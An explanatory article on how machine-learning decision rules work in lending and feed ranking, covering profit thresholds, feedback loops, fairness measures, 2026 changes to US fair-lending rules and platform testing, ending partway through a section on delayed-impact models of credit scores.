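# Machine-learning decision rules in lending and recommendation: design guidelines, social harms, and auditing after deployment

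## How a prediction becomes a loan decision or a ranked feed

Machine learning is a set of methods for building a predictive formula, or model, from records of past cases. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay. Social networks, video sites and music services use them to estimate what a user will click on, watch or share. A decision rule then turns the estimate into an action, such as approving or refusing a loan application, or placing one post above another.

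Software made decisions about people long before machine learning. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes agencies that translate written eligibility rules into code, and essay-grading programs that copy the judgement of human graders. When lenders use repayment histories, the approval criteria come instead from patterns in what past borrowers did. Nobody wrote these criteria down beforehand, so anyone who wants to check them has no written policy to read.

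### From a credit file to a loan

A model needs training data, meaning past cases for which its builder has both the starting facts and the result. According to a Federal Reserve report on credit scoring, the US credit agencies assembled this data for an early version of VantageScore, a widely available credit score, by taking people's credit records as they stood in June 2003 and looking up how accounts had performed by June 2005. For version 4.0, VantageScore used 45 million anonymised credit files from 2014 to 2016 and checked which borrowers defaulted within 24 months, according to its *Lender FAQs*.

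The outcome a model predicts is called its target. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay the loan, but credit-bureau scores predict a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one the lender cares about. VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* explains that the scores predict whether someone will fall 90 days or more behind on any obligation in the following 24 months. A borrower who keeps up with a new car loan but falls 90 days behind on a store card in that time therefore counts as a bad outcome, while one who first stops paying in the third year does not.

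A fitted model takes a new applicant's file and returns a prediction, such as an 80% chance of repayment. A decision rule then turns that prediction into a decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Zurich, gives the rule's simplest form as a threshold, where the lender approves everyone whose prediction is above a fixed number and refuses everyone else. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses "decision rule" more broadly, for the whole process from an applicant's file to a decision. Baumann's narrower meaning is more convenient because a lender can change the threshold without changing the model.

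Where should a lender that wants profit put the threshold? Suppose a repaid loan earns $g$, a default costs $l$, a refusal costs nothing, and the applicant repays with probability $p$. The expected profit on the loan is

$$p\,g-(1-p)\,l,$$

which is positive only when

$$p>\frac{l}{g+l}.$$

The value on the right is the break-even point, the repayment probability at which the lender expects neither profit nor loss. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 5, the break-even point is 5/6, or about 83%. For example, if five of six borrowers repay and one defaults, the lender earns 5 units and loses 5.

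A lender can plausibly lose five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) considers a bank that earns only the interest, loses the whole loan on a default, and has no other costs. The size of the loan cancels out, so the bank breaks even when the probability of repayment is $1/(1+z)$, where $z$ is the total interest as a share of the loan. At 20% interest, the loss is five times the profit and the break-even probability is 5/6. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues ran experiments on US credit scores with losses of 4 and 10 times the profit, which put the break-even probability at 80% and about 91%.

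The lender's costs, not the model, determine the threshold, so two lenders with the same score for an applicant can sensibly make different decisions. If a repaid loan earns the lender one unit and a default loses five, an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying has an expected value of minus 0.2 units. The lender therefore refuses, although four out of five such applicants would have repaid. The derivation treats $p$ as the true probability of repaying this loan, but the lender has only an estimate, often of the chance of repayment trouble on any of the applicant's accounts.

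The last stage is retraining, when the builder fits the model again on newer records. VantageScore describes its 4.0 model as static, meaning the formula does not change once the research behind it is done. A lender with its own model can refit it on its past loans, but those records show repayment results only for the applicants it approved.

### From a user's history to a ranked feed

A feed has the same parts. The training data are records of what users did with posts they saw. The model has several targets instead of one, and all are kinds of engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. *From Features to Transformers* (2025) describes the baseline version of LinkedIn's feed model, which predicts whether a member will like, comment on, share, vote on, click on or linger over a post.

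The platform has to boil these predictions down to one number per post, because a feed has only one order. That number is the ranking score. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the one for Instagram Feed as a weighted sum:

$$s(c)=\sum_j w_j\,p_j(c).$$

Here $c$ is a candidate post, $p_j(c)$ is the prediction for action $j$ (such as the probability of a like or the expected seconds of viewing), and $w_j$ is the weight the company gives that action. Instagram's production formula is built around this weighted sum, though it also multiplies some groups of terms. LinkedIn's baseline also combines its predictions linearly. In the late stage of ranking, Instagram scores a few hundred candidates each time a user's app requests posts. In the plain form of the decision rule, the platform then sorts the candidates by score, highest first. A post only needs to score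 higher than the other candidates, since there is no break-even point to clear.

Meta, which owns Instagram, tunes the weights in live experiments against a few company-wide metrics rather than deriving them from the training data. The formula is separate from the learned models, so engineers can add a term by changing a configuration. Chen and colleagues say such a change can be shipped or reverted within hours. A feed can therefore change noticeably while every predictive model behind it stays the same.

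The targets are again rather loose proxies. On Instagram, the predicted probability of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked posts in the past, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits, regardless of the post. The platform records when the user scrolls, taps or closes the app, and can retrain on those records.

### What lending and ranking have in common

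Lending and recommendation systems both optimize a proxy. They are used to make repeated decisions about the same population, and they are trained on results that their earlier decisions helped produce. A platform has no record of how a user would have reacted to a post it never showed, and a lender has no record of whether a loan it never made would have been repaid.

The differences matter for what can go wrong. Credit is a scarce good: money lent to one applicant is not available to another, and a refused applicant goes without. A platform can show the same post to any number of people at almost no cost, and what it rations is attention. (For the people who make the posts, places at the top are scarce enough. Baumann gives the example of a recommender that slightly favours certain creators, whose lead then grows because popularity itself becomes a signal of quality.)

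Lending and recommendation also differ in frequency, since someone may apply for credit a handful of times in a decade but open a feed a dozen times in a day. A single loan refusal can decide whether a family buys a house. A single ranking has almost no effect, so if a feed harms its users in ordinary use, the harm will nearly always build up over many rankings.

Lenders also work under much older and heavier regulation than feed-ranking platforms, which developed with far fewer legal requirements to meet before launch. Wilms and Heitz mention lenders' legal obligation to search for less discriminatory alternatives, meaning other models that serve the lender's purpose about as well with smaller differences between groups. Researchers have also tended to study lending and feed ranking separately. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025)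 covers institutions such as courts, hospitals and lenders, where staff can act on a prediction and the people it concerns can only respond, appeal or contest. It excludes online platforms.

### Emergent harm

A harm is emergent if it arises only through repeated decisions or their interaction with people over time, and if a reviewer with the complete file of any one decision would find nothing wrong in it.

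This leaves out the most familiar failure, an inaccurate model. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system that missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside test while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. A tester can find that fault just by comparing predictions with outcomes. They also cite systems that predict well but do little good, which is a disappointment but not an emergent harm. For example, an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak or null effects on student success.

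Bias in a single decision is a separate problem. Baumann describes a widely used health-care algorithm that treated a patient's past costs as a proxy for medical need, so fewer Black patients got extra support. The whole fault is present in one round of decisions, and fairness measures can catch faults of this kind.

An emergent harm can occur without anyone intending it, whereas deliberate misuse requires someone who intends the result, such as a lender who sets a rule to keep out a neighbourhood or someone who uses a thousand fake accounts to push up a post.

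These kinds of harm overlap. A biased decision can start a process that later makes the bias worse. Some applicants open several credit lines to look better on paper, without becoming any more able to repay. One person doing this is gaming the lender, but if thousands of ordinary applicants do it because the rule rewards it, a given score gradually stops indicating the same ability to repay, and the harm begins to look emergent.

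### Feedback loops

Emergent harms usually arise through feedback loops, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), reprinted in Baumann's thesis, sorts these loops into five kinds according to the part of the process that a decision alters.

| Kind of loop | What the decision changes | In lending | In a feed |
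|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | A group with many refusals stops applying | Users who see nothing for them leave |
| Individual | The person | A loan alters a borrower's real ability to repay | Recommended articles shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repayment raises a credit score and default lowers it | Viewing time depends on what the platform showed |
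| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | A post gets extra clicks because it stands first |
| ML model | The data for retraining | Only approved applicants produce repayment records | Only posts that users saw produce clicks |

Several kinds of feedback loop can run at once. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people change their behaviour strategically to get a better decision, as with the extra credit lines. Researchers use the term performative prediction when deploying a model changes the population it predicts, and the individual and outcome loops are the plainest examples. The scheme is a little wider than the definition of a feedback loop suggests, because a feature loop can run through a model that never retrains. For example, a fixed scoring model still gives a borrower a different credit score when the borrower's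 file changes.

A feedback loop can reduce prediction errors, so it is not harmful in itself. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error shrank to about zero as the recommender gathered new, accurate observations of these users.

In this invented example of the outcome loop, which might meet the definition of emergent harm, a group of loan applicants would repay with probability 80% at a total interest of 20%. The break-even point at that rate is 83%, so the lender raises the interest to 30%, which lowers the break-even point to 77%, and approves them. The larger instalments reduce actual repayment to 75%, and the lender loses money. After retraining on the new records, it needs interest above 33% to profit from similar applicants, and charging that reduces repayment further. In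 each file, the rate matches the predicted risk, and if the process settles, the predictions will also be accurate.

Only the escalation from round to round is emergent, because no single contract shows it. A reviewer who knew that more expensive loans cause defaults could spot the first five points of extra risk in one contract. Pagan and colleagues describe the mechanism but do not measure its strength at a real lender.

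Their simulation of a sampling loop is a clearer example of a feed. It has 1,000 users in two groups, whose average interest in an item is 0.7 and 0.3. The platform shows the item to anyone whose predicted chance of clicking exceeds 50%, and the prediction does not use group membership. Users who are not shown the item leave, and each is replaced by a newcomer whose chance of belonging to either group equals that group's current share of the platform. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group has fallen from 504 users to 89, and it stays at that size. The model measured everyone's interest without error, and each person who was not shown the item probably did not want it, so a reviewer checking the decisions one at a time would approve them all.

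This result depends a good deal on the assumptions that there is one item, that one disappointment is enough to drive a user away, and that newcomers resemble the users who stayed. A real feed can offer something else to a person who dislikes the first video. The simulation shows that sound decisions can produce a lopsided population of users, but not how often they do. Whether the loss of users is a harm also depends on the platform's purpose. It matters less on a site for fishing videos than on one where people find work.

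## What the design guidelines check before launch

Before launching a new credit model, US lenders normally check which facts it uses, how well it predicts, and whether they can give refused applicants a reason. They also compare approval rates between groups and look for another model that predicts as well with smaller gaps in those rates. Recommendation platforms check less, and mostly by choice. Nearly all of this testing uses past data and covers one decision rule at a time. In 2026 federal agencies withdrew or loosened several of the credit requirements, so lenders now do some of this work voluntarily or because other laws still require it.

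### Which inputs a credit model may use

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 and expanded in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who live on public assistance or who have used their consumer-credit rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, details lenders' duties in Regulation B.

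A modeller leaves race, sex and the other protected traits out of the inputs. Age is an exception. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that amended the regulation in April, the Act lets a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but the lender may not count an elderly applicant's age against them.

Leaving out a column does not remove its information from the data, because postcodes, surnames and spending patterns all carry some of it. A model with hundreds of inputs can recover much of the rest by combining them, even if nobody at the lender chose to do this. A review of the input list will show whether a lender uses sex directly, but not whether its model uses shopping data as a proxy for sex.

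### Model validation

Validation means testing whether a model performs as its builders expect. US bank supervisors described how to do it in a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three bank regulators replaced that letter with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the same three parts.

Reviewers first judge the model's conceptual soundness. They examine why the developers chose its design, inputs and data, and how it compares with other models. Outcomes analysis then compares the model's predictions with what happened. If a bank expected 5% of a batch of loans to default and 8% did, it may have to recalibrate or rebuild the model. Developers run these tests on loans they kept out of the training data, including loans from a later period. Ongoing monitoring repeats the comparison after launch, as products, customers and markets change,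 so a bank that follows the guidance should notice when its predictions drift.

A review before launch need not cover much about borrowers. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas its 2011 letter referred to adverse consequences more broadly. If a model predicts accurately and makes money but gradually reduces lending in a neighbourhood, then unless someone sues over it, the bank has little model risk by this definition. The guidance recommends assessing risk across models that share data or assumptions, but only within one bank. If ten lenders buy the same score, none of them has to consider what happens to an applicant whom all ten refuse.

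The new guidance is also softer. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. It leaves out generative AI, which is a small gap for credit scoring because most scoring models are of the conventional predictive kind. As Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists, the regulators also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should review credit scoring models. (EU lenders have separate duties under the AI Act.)

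### Reasons for refusal

A US lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant why, normally within 30 days. Regulation B requires specific, principal reasons, and falling short of the lender's minimum score does not count as one. The CFPB's 2026 amendments to the regulation did not change this requirement.

A lender using a traditional scorecard can easily find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. It then reports the largest shortfalls. In a machine-learning model the inputs interact, so staff use a method that divides the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. Changing the reference score can change the reasons given for the same refusal.

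The reasons in the notices explain an applicant's score, but addressing them doesn't guarantee approval next time. "Too many recently opened accounts" can be a true reason even if waiting a year would not get the applicant a loan. Applicants also learn from the notices what raises a score, which helps honest borrowers but is one way that people start gaming scores.

### Comparing groups

The approval-rate ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the rate of the group that does best. If a lender approves 30% of applicants from group B and 50% from group A, the ratio is

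$$\frac{0.30}{0.50}=0.6.$$

In 1978, US federal agencies set a benchmark of four-fifths, or 0.8, for hiring tests, and lenders adopted it as a rule of thumb. A ratio of 0.6 is well below it. To reach 0.8 with group A unchanged, the lender would have to approve 40% of group B.

The ratio is crude because it ignores both refusal rates and sample size. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, although the lender refuses the second group five times as often. Three approvals out of ten against five out of ten also gives 0.6, but with so few applicants the difference could easily be chance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency that polices many lenders other than banks, names the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies" in its August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact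 Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*.

Outside mortgages, a lender usually does not know its applicants' race, because Regulation B generally bars it from asking. Analysts estimate it from surname and address, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For race $r$, surname $s$ and neighbourhood $g$, the estimate is

$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}.$$

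Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. An applicant with that name and address then has a 75% estimated chance of being Black. The FTC objects that enforcers who use this method infer discrimination from a disparity that is itself inferred from names and addresses. The objection has limited merit. Errors about individuals partly cancel out in a group average, but they distort the gap if the people the method misclassifies also differ in income.

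Researchers have more exact measures than the ratio. Write $D=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, $S$ for the predicted probability of repayment and $A$ for the group. Demographic parity means that the lender approves both groups at the same rate:

$$P(D=1\mid A=a)=P(D=1\mid A=b).$$

Equal opportunity applies the same comparison only to people who would repay:

$$P(D=1\mid Y=1,A=a)=P(D=1\mid Y=1,A=b).$$

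Calibration concerns the prediction and not the decision. Among applicants from either group with a predicted probability of $s$, a share $s$ should in fact repay:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=b)=s.$$

These measures can disagree about the same lender. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above the break-even point of 83%. Its model gives every applicant either a 90% or a 60% chance of repaying, and both figures are accurate in both groups.

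| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Predicted at 90%, approved | 50 | 30 |
| Predicted at 60%, refused | 50 | 70 |
| Would repay | 75 | 69 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 45 | 27 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, but it fails demographic parity, again with a ratio of 0.6. It also fails equal opportunity, since 60% of group A's good borrowers get a loan, compared with 39% of group B's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved more generally, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), that if a score is calibrated, the average score for repayers and the average score for defaulters cannot both be equal across groups unless the groups repay at equal rates or the predictions are perfect.

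The example also shows how a lender might pass the ratio test. It expects a profit of 0.4 units on each of its 80 loans, or 32 in all. Approving ten more people from group B, each with a 60% chance of repaying, would raise the ratio to 0.8 and cost 14 units. Refusing 13 good applicants from group A would raise it to 0.81 and cost only 5.2 units. The cheaper option helps nobody in group B, and under the other option four of the ten new borrowers will probably default. This is one reason to think that a static fairness rule can harm the people it is meant to help. If the groups are racial, both adjustments are also illegal, because the lender would be treating people differently by race.

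### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A lawful way to narrow the gap is to use a better model and apply it to everyone. Suppose rent payment records split the 70 refused applicants in group B into 20 with a 90% chance of repaying and 50 with a 48% chance, but add no information about group A. The lender would then approve 50 people in each group, and its expected profit would rise from 32 units to 40. Part of the original gap arose because the first model's data couldn't distinguish those 20 applicants from the other 50.

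Real searches seldom go so well, but they too rely on the fact that many models can predict about equally well and still differ in whom they approve. The lender's analysts train many variants by dropping or adding inputs, changing the settings, or adding a penalty for group differences to the quantity that training minimises. They discard every variant that predicts clearly worse than the original and compare the gaps between groups in the rest. They need actual or estimated data on race or sex for that comparison, but the model they pick does not take either as an input.

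In disparate-impact law, this search is the last of three steps. A neutral practice with a disproportionate effect is lawful if it serves a legitimate business need, unless some less disparate means would serve that need as well. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) treats the search as an exact optimisation problem. Its method finds the linear model with the smallest group gap, for example in the share of good borrowers refused, subject to hard limits on error rates. If that model has a smaller gap than the lender's, it proves that an alternative exists. If the lender's model is already at the minimum, the method certifies that there is no linear alternative. In tests on consumer-finance data, common training methods left gaps that the lender could have avoided. The certificate covers only linear models with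 the same inputs and data, so it could not have ruled out the rent records as an alternative.

*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) sets out the limits of any such search. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can almost always construct a less discriminatory rule by swapping a few defaulters from one group for a few repayers from the other, but it is much harder to tell whether that rule would do as well on next year's applicants. The groups' sizes and repayment rates also restrict which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. For instance, a perfect model approves each group at exactly its repayment rate, so any difference in repayment rates becomes a difference in approval rates. Finding the best alternative is computationally intractable in the worst case. An alternative that meets the lender's business need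 can also leave borrowers worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group.

The same paper shows that imperfect searches that need little computation often find a workable model with smaller gaps, so a lender cannot plausibly use the difficulty of the problem as an excuse. No method settles how much profit or accuracy a model can lose and still do "about as well". A lender that tolerates no loss will find fewer alternatives than one that accepts a loss too small to distinguish from chance.

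### How US law changed in 2026

A lender's duty to make these comparisons depends on whether the law recognises disparate impact. Regulation B did so for almost fifty years, after the Federal Reserve added an "effects test" in 1977 based on congressional committee reports. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 90 days later, that deletes the test and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for one. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the rule the most significant change since the regulation began.

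The CFPB's main argument rests on the wording of the statutes. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, largely because that Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase about consequences. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a trait and has no such phrase. Critics replied that the Court had used "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate-impact doctrine, three years before Congress passed ECOA. They also cited a 1976 report in which a Senate committee told courts and agencies they could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB gives committee reports little weight against the statute's text.

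The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and the CFPB and FTC disagree about what the lower courts have held. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that accepted such claims, with little analysis, and two that assumed they were allowed without deciding the issue. The FTC, citing a Justice Department opinion of 12 June 2026, says no appeals court has accepted them.

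The textual dispute reflects a disagreement about how the doctrine affects lenders. Both agencies believe that fear of lawsuits pushes lenders to balance approvals by race, which the agencies consider unconstitutional. The CFPB adds that the liability burdens developers of AI models that might widen access to credit. The critics, who wrote most of the roughly 64,500 public comments, respond that intent is very hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision.

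The critics have the stronger argument on that last point. Under the new wording, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a group. Nobody intends the proxies that a model learns in training. A lender that discovers such a proxy and keeps using it has arguably "applied" it intentionally, but a lender that never looks runs no such risk, so the rule gives lenders a reason not to look. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, but the Bureau declined to put an answer in the regulation.

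The FTC went further in its August statement, saying it will bring no disparate-impact claims in any context and no discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair business practices. It will still sue lenders for intentional discrimination. The Commission quotes a commentator's remark that "just about everything has a disparate impact", and the invented lender supports this, since its accurate score produced a ratio of 0.6 without any bad faith. But under the disparate-impact doctrine, a gap alone was not enough to establish a violation. The business-need and alternative steps exist to separate avoidable gaps from the rest. The FTC responds that the business-need defence gives little protection in practice.

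It is less clear how the search for alternative models fits into this argument. The chosen model treats two applicants with identical files alike, whatever their race, but the lender chose it partly by looking at racial outcomes, which is what the agencies object to. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, a campaign group's commentary, defends disparate impact as a key tool against policies that appear neutral but have discriminatory effects.

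Disparate impact still applies to US mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act, and to other loans under some state laws. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that by 3 September 2026 California's legislature had passed a bill, not then law, to let the state step up enforcement of its lending and housing discrimination laws. On 29 October the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in the federal district court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that they are challenging the end of the effects test and two other changes in the same rule. Under one of those changes, the ban on discouraging people from applying covers only statements, so a lender's choice of where to open branches no longer counts.

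### Special purpose credit programs

The lawsuit's remaining target is the new limits on special purpose credit programs, which lend to people whom ordinary standards leave out. For example, a program might offer a mortgage with a smaller deposit to first-time buyers from a group that banks have long underserved. ECOA usually bans lenders from discriminating on the basis of a protected trait, but it lets them restrict such a program to people who share one if the program meets the CFPB's standards. A lender can therefore reach applicants its model would refuse, without changing the model.

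Under the old standards, a for-profit lender could run a credit program for an underserved group if it had a written plan and the group's members probably would not get the credit otherwise, or would get it on worse terms. The CFPB now bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use religion, marital status, age or public-assistance income, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise not get the credit because of that trait. Consumer advocates commented that no lender would sign a statement to that effect, because it would be admitting that it would otherwise break the law. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* concludes that the rule practically eliminates for-profit programs for historically underserved groups.

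The CFPB supports its stricter test with a 1976 conference report, which describes the exemption as meant for consumers who would "effectively be denied credit". An industry commenter pointed out that the Bureau had just dismissed the same Act's legislative history on disparate impact. The contrast is awkward, although the Bureau can reply that the Act expressly leaves the standards for these programs to its regulations.

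Federal agencies then withdrew older guidance. The CFPB rescinded its own advisory opinion on 17 June, the Federal Reserve withdrew a 2022 joint statement on 21 August, and the other agencies rescinded the same statement on 25 August (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Federal Agencies Jointly Rescind 2022 Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs*, 2026). The statement had encouraged lenders to offer special purpose credit programs, according to Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026). The agencies said they did not want lenders to rely on it for discriminatory activities.

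### What platforms check

No US law comparable to ECOA governs the ranking of posts. In 2020 Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, proposed using the ban on unfair practices against discriminatory algorithms throughout the economy, but the August statement rules that out for now. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks. Otherwise, companies largely rely on their own checks.

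Engineers first test offline accuracy by training the new model on records up to a certain date and having it predict what users did next. A common measure is the probability that the model gives a post the user clicked a higher prediction than one the user passed over, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Users could click only the posts that the old ranking showed them, so the test favours models that agree with the old ranking.

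A promising model goes on to an A/B test. The platform randomly gives a small share of users the new ranking, often for a week or two, and compares their clicks, viewing time and return visits with everyone else's. Because users are assigned at random, this gives better evidence of cause and effect than anything a lender normally collects before launch. But the test measures only engagement, and only briefly, so a ranking that raises viewing time in the first two weeks and wears people out by the sixth month would still pass the test.

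Content rules apply to individual posts. To test a filter, reviewers label a sample of posts, and engineers measure what share of the posts it flags break the rules and what share of the rule-breaking posts it catches. If a teenager lingers over one dieting video and is then sent two hundred in a week, the videos might do real harm, but the filter would pass them all because none breaks a rule on its own.

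Diversity checks at least look at a whole list. One measure is the average difference between pairs of posts,

$$\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(i,j),$$

where $k$ is the number of posts and $d(i,j)$ runs from 0 for two posts on the same topic to 1 for unrelated ones. A feed of five football posts and five cooking posts has 45 pairs, of which 25 mix the topics, so it gets 25/45, or 0.56. Ziegler and colleagues tested a related measure on a book-recommendation site in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (2005). Readers were more satisfied with moderately varied lists, although by the usual accuracy measures those lists were worse. The measure covers one list at a time, however. Somebody who gets the same mix of football and cooking every day for a year gets a respectable 0.56 every day.

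### What the checks take for granted

Credit and feed checks look very different, but they lean on the same assumptions.

| Assumption | Where a check relies on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The population stays as it was | Tests on past loans or past clicks | Applicants and users respond to the rule, or leave |
| The outcomes are on record | Outcomes analysis, equal opportunity, offline accuracy | Refused applicants leave no repayment record, and unseen posts no clicks |
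| There is one decision-maker | The approval-rate ratio at a single lender | An applicant meets a similar model at every lender |
| Decisions do not affect one another | Adding up profit or errors case by case | Refusals across a district hurt its shops, and so the borrowers who work there |
| The target is sound | Every accuracy test | A missed store-card payment counts as failure, and compulsive viewing as success |

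Missing outcomes are a particular problem for equal opportunity. The invented lender's table includes the 30 people in group A and the 42 in group B who would have repaid but got no loan. A real lender would see repayment results only for its 80 borrowers, not for the other 120 applicants, so it could not calculate the measure from its own records.

How much these assumptions matter depends on scale and time. A credit union that makes a few hundred loans a year can reasonably treat its town's population as fixed. But a credit score that most of a country's lenders use will affect the population it scores, and a feed that a billion people open every day will affect its users.

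### Critics of the checks, and a defence

Selbst, boyd and colleagues made the best-known case against this style of testing in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They argue that computer scientists define the system too narrowly, as only the data and the model, and then prove fairness properties within those limits. They name five traps. The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that determines the result. For example, a court's risk score may meet a formal definition of fairness, but what happens to defendants also depends on how judges respond to it. The ripple-effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, which for a lender includes applicants who learn how to raise their scores. The other three are using a tool in a setting it was not built for (portability), treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness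 (formalism), and assuming that the answer must be a piece of technology (solutionism).

Liu, Raji and colleagues build a research programme on a similar criticism. They see deploying a predictive system as a policy change, which should be evaluated by how it changes people's outcomes. Those outcomes depend on the decisions made using the predictions, so in their view testing accuracy alone is not enough to validate the whole system. Their approach offers methods, such as experiments and causal estimates, while the earlier critique mostly gives warnings. But it also costs far more, and a lender cannot finish the evaluation before launch because the outcomes do not exist yet.

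A sensible argument for the simple checks is that they can be enforced. An examiner can compute an approval-rate ratio from a spreadsheet, and a court can decide whether a refusal letter gave a specific reason. It would hardly ever be possible to prove that a lender had broken a duty to consider the whole social system. Simple checks also find real faults. Exposing the health-care algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients takes little more than comparing patients' recorded costs with how ill they actually were. The consumer advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) describes several cases in which disparate-impact analysis led lenders to fairer practices, and complains that the CFPB could not produce one concrete example of the harms it feared. The advocates chose these cases themselves, so the cases show that the analysis can work, but not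 how often it does.

A simple check can detect signs of even an emergent harm. In Pagan and colleagues' simulation of the shrinking user group, a calibration test would have found nothing wrong. Counting how often each group was shown the item would have revealed a large gap on the first day, but not that the gap would soon drive people away.

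## Working out what a lending rule does to borrowers

Approval often helps an applicant, but a borrower who defaults ends up with a worse credit record than someone the lender turned away. Comparing approval rates before launch misses this harm because it counts every approval as good for the applicant. To work out whether a decision rule helps the people it approves, researchers have to add an assumption about how each decision changes the borrower.

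### One round of lending

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu and colleagues use a very simple assumption. Applicants with credit score $x$ repay with probability $\rho(x)$. Repayment raises the borrower's score by $c_+$ points, default lowers it by $c_-$ points, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The expected change for an approved applicant is therefore

$$\Delta(x)=\rho(x)\,c_+-(1-\rho(x))\,c_-.$$

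The experiments use a credit score scale from 300 to 850, with a gain of 75 points for repaying a loan and a loss of 150 for defaulting. An applicant who repays with probability $p$ can expect a change of $75p-150(1-p)$, or $225p-150$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 67%. The invented lender of the earlier sections, which earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, needs a repayment probability of 83% to break even. Between 67% and 83%, the lender refuses loans that would raise the applicant's score on average.

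At a repayment probability of 75%, for example, the borrower's score rises by 18.75 points on average, because three in four such borrowers gain 75 points and one in four loses 150. The lender loses an average of 0.5 units. At 60%, the borrower's score falls by an average of 15 points and the lender loses an average of 1.4 units.

In this model, a lender that only wants profit never lowers any group's average score if its break-even point is higher than the borrower's, because it never lends to anyone whose score it should expect to fall. A high enough interest rate removes this protection. For example, a lender that loses the whole loan on a default and charges total interest of 60% breaks even at a 62.5% chance of repayment. That is below the borrower's break-even point, so the lender can profit from borrowers whose scores will fall on average.

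### How equal approval rates can lower a group's scores

Suppose a lender approves the members of a group in order of score, starting from the top. The average score change across the whole group, including the people it refuses, is

$$\Delta\mu=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$ and $\tau(x)$ is the share of those people whom the lender approves. Plotting $\Delta\mu$ against the group's approval rate gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. It starts at zero, rises while the lender is adding people who repay with a probability above 67%, and then falls. If the group has enough risky applicants, the curve eventually drops below zero.

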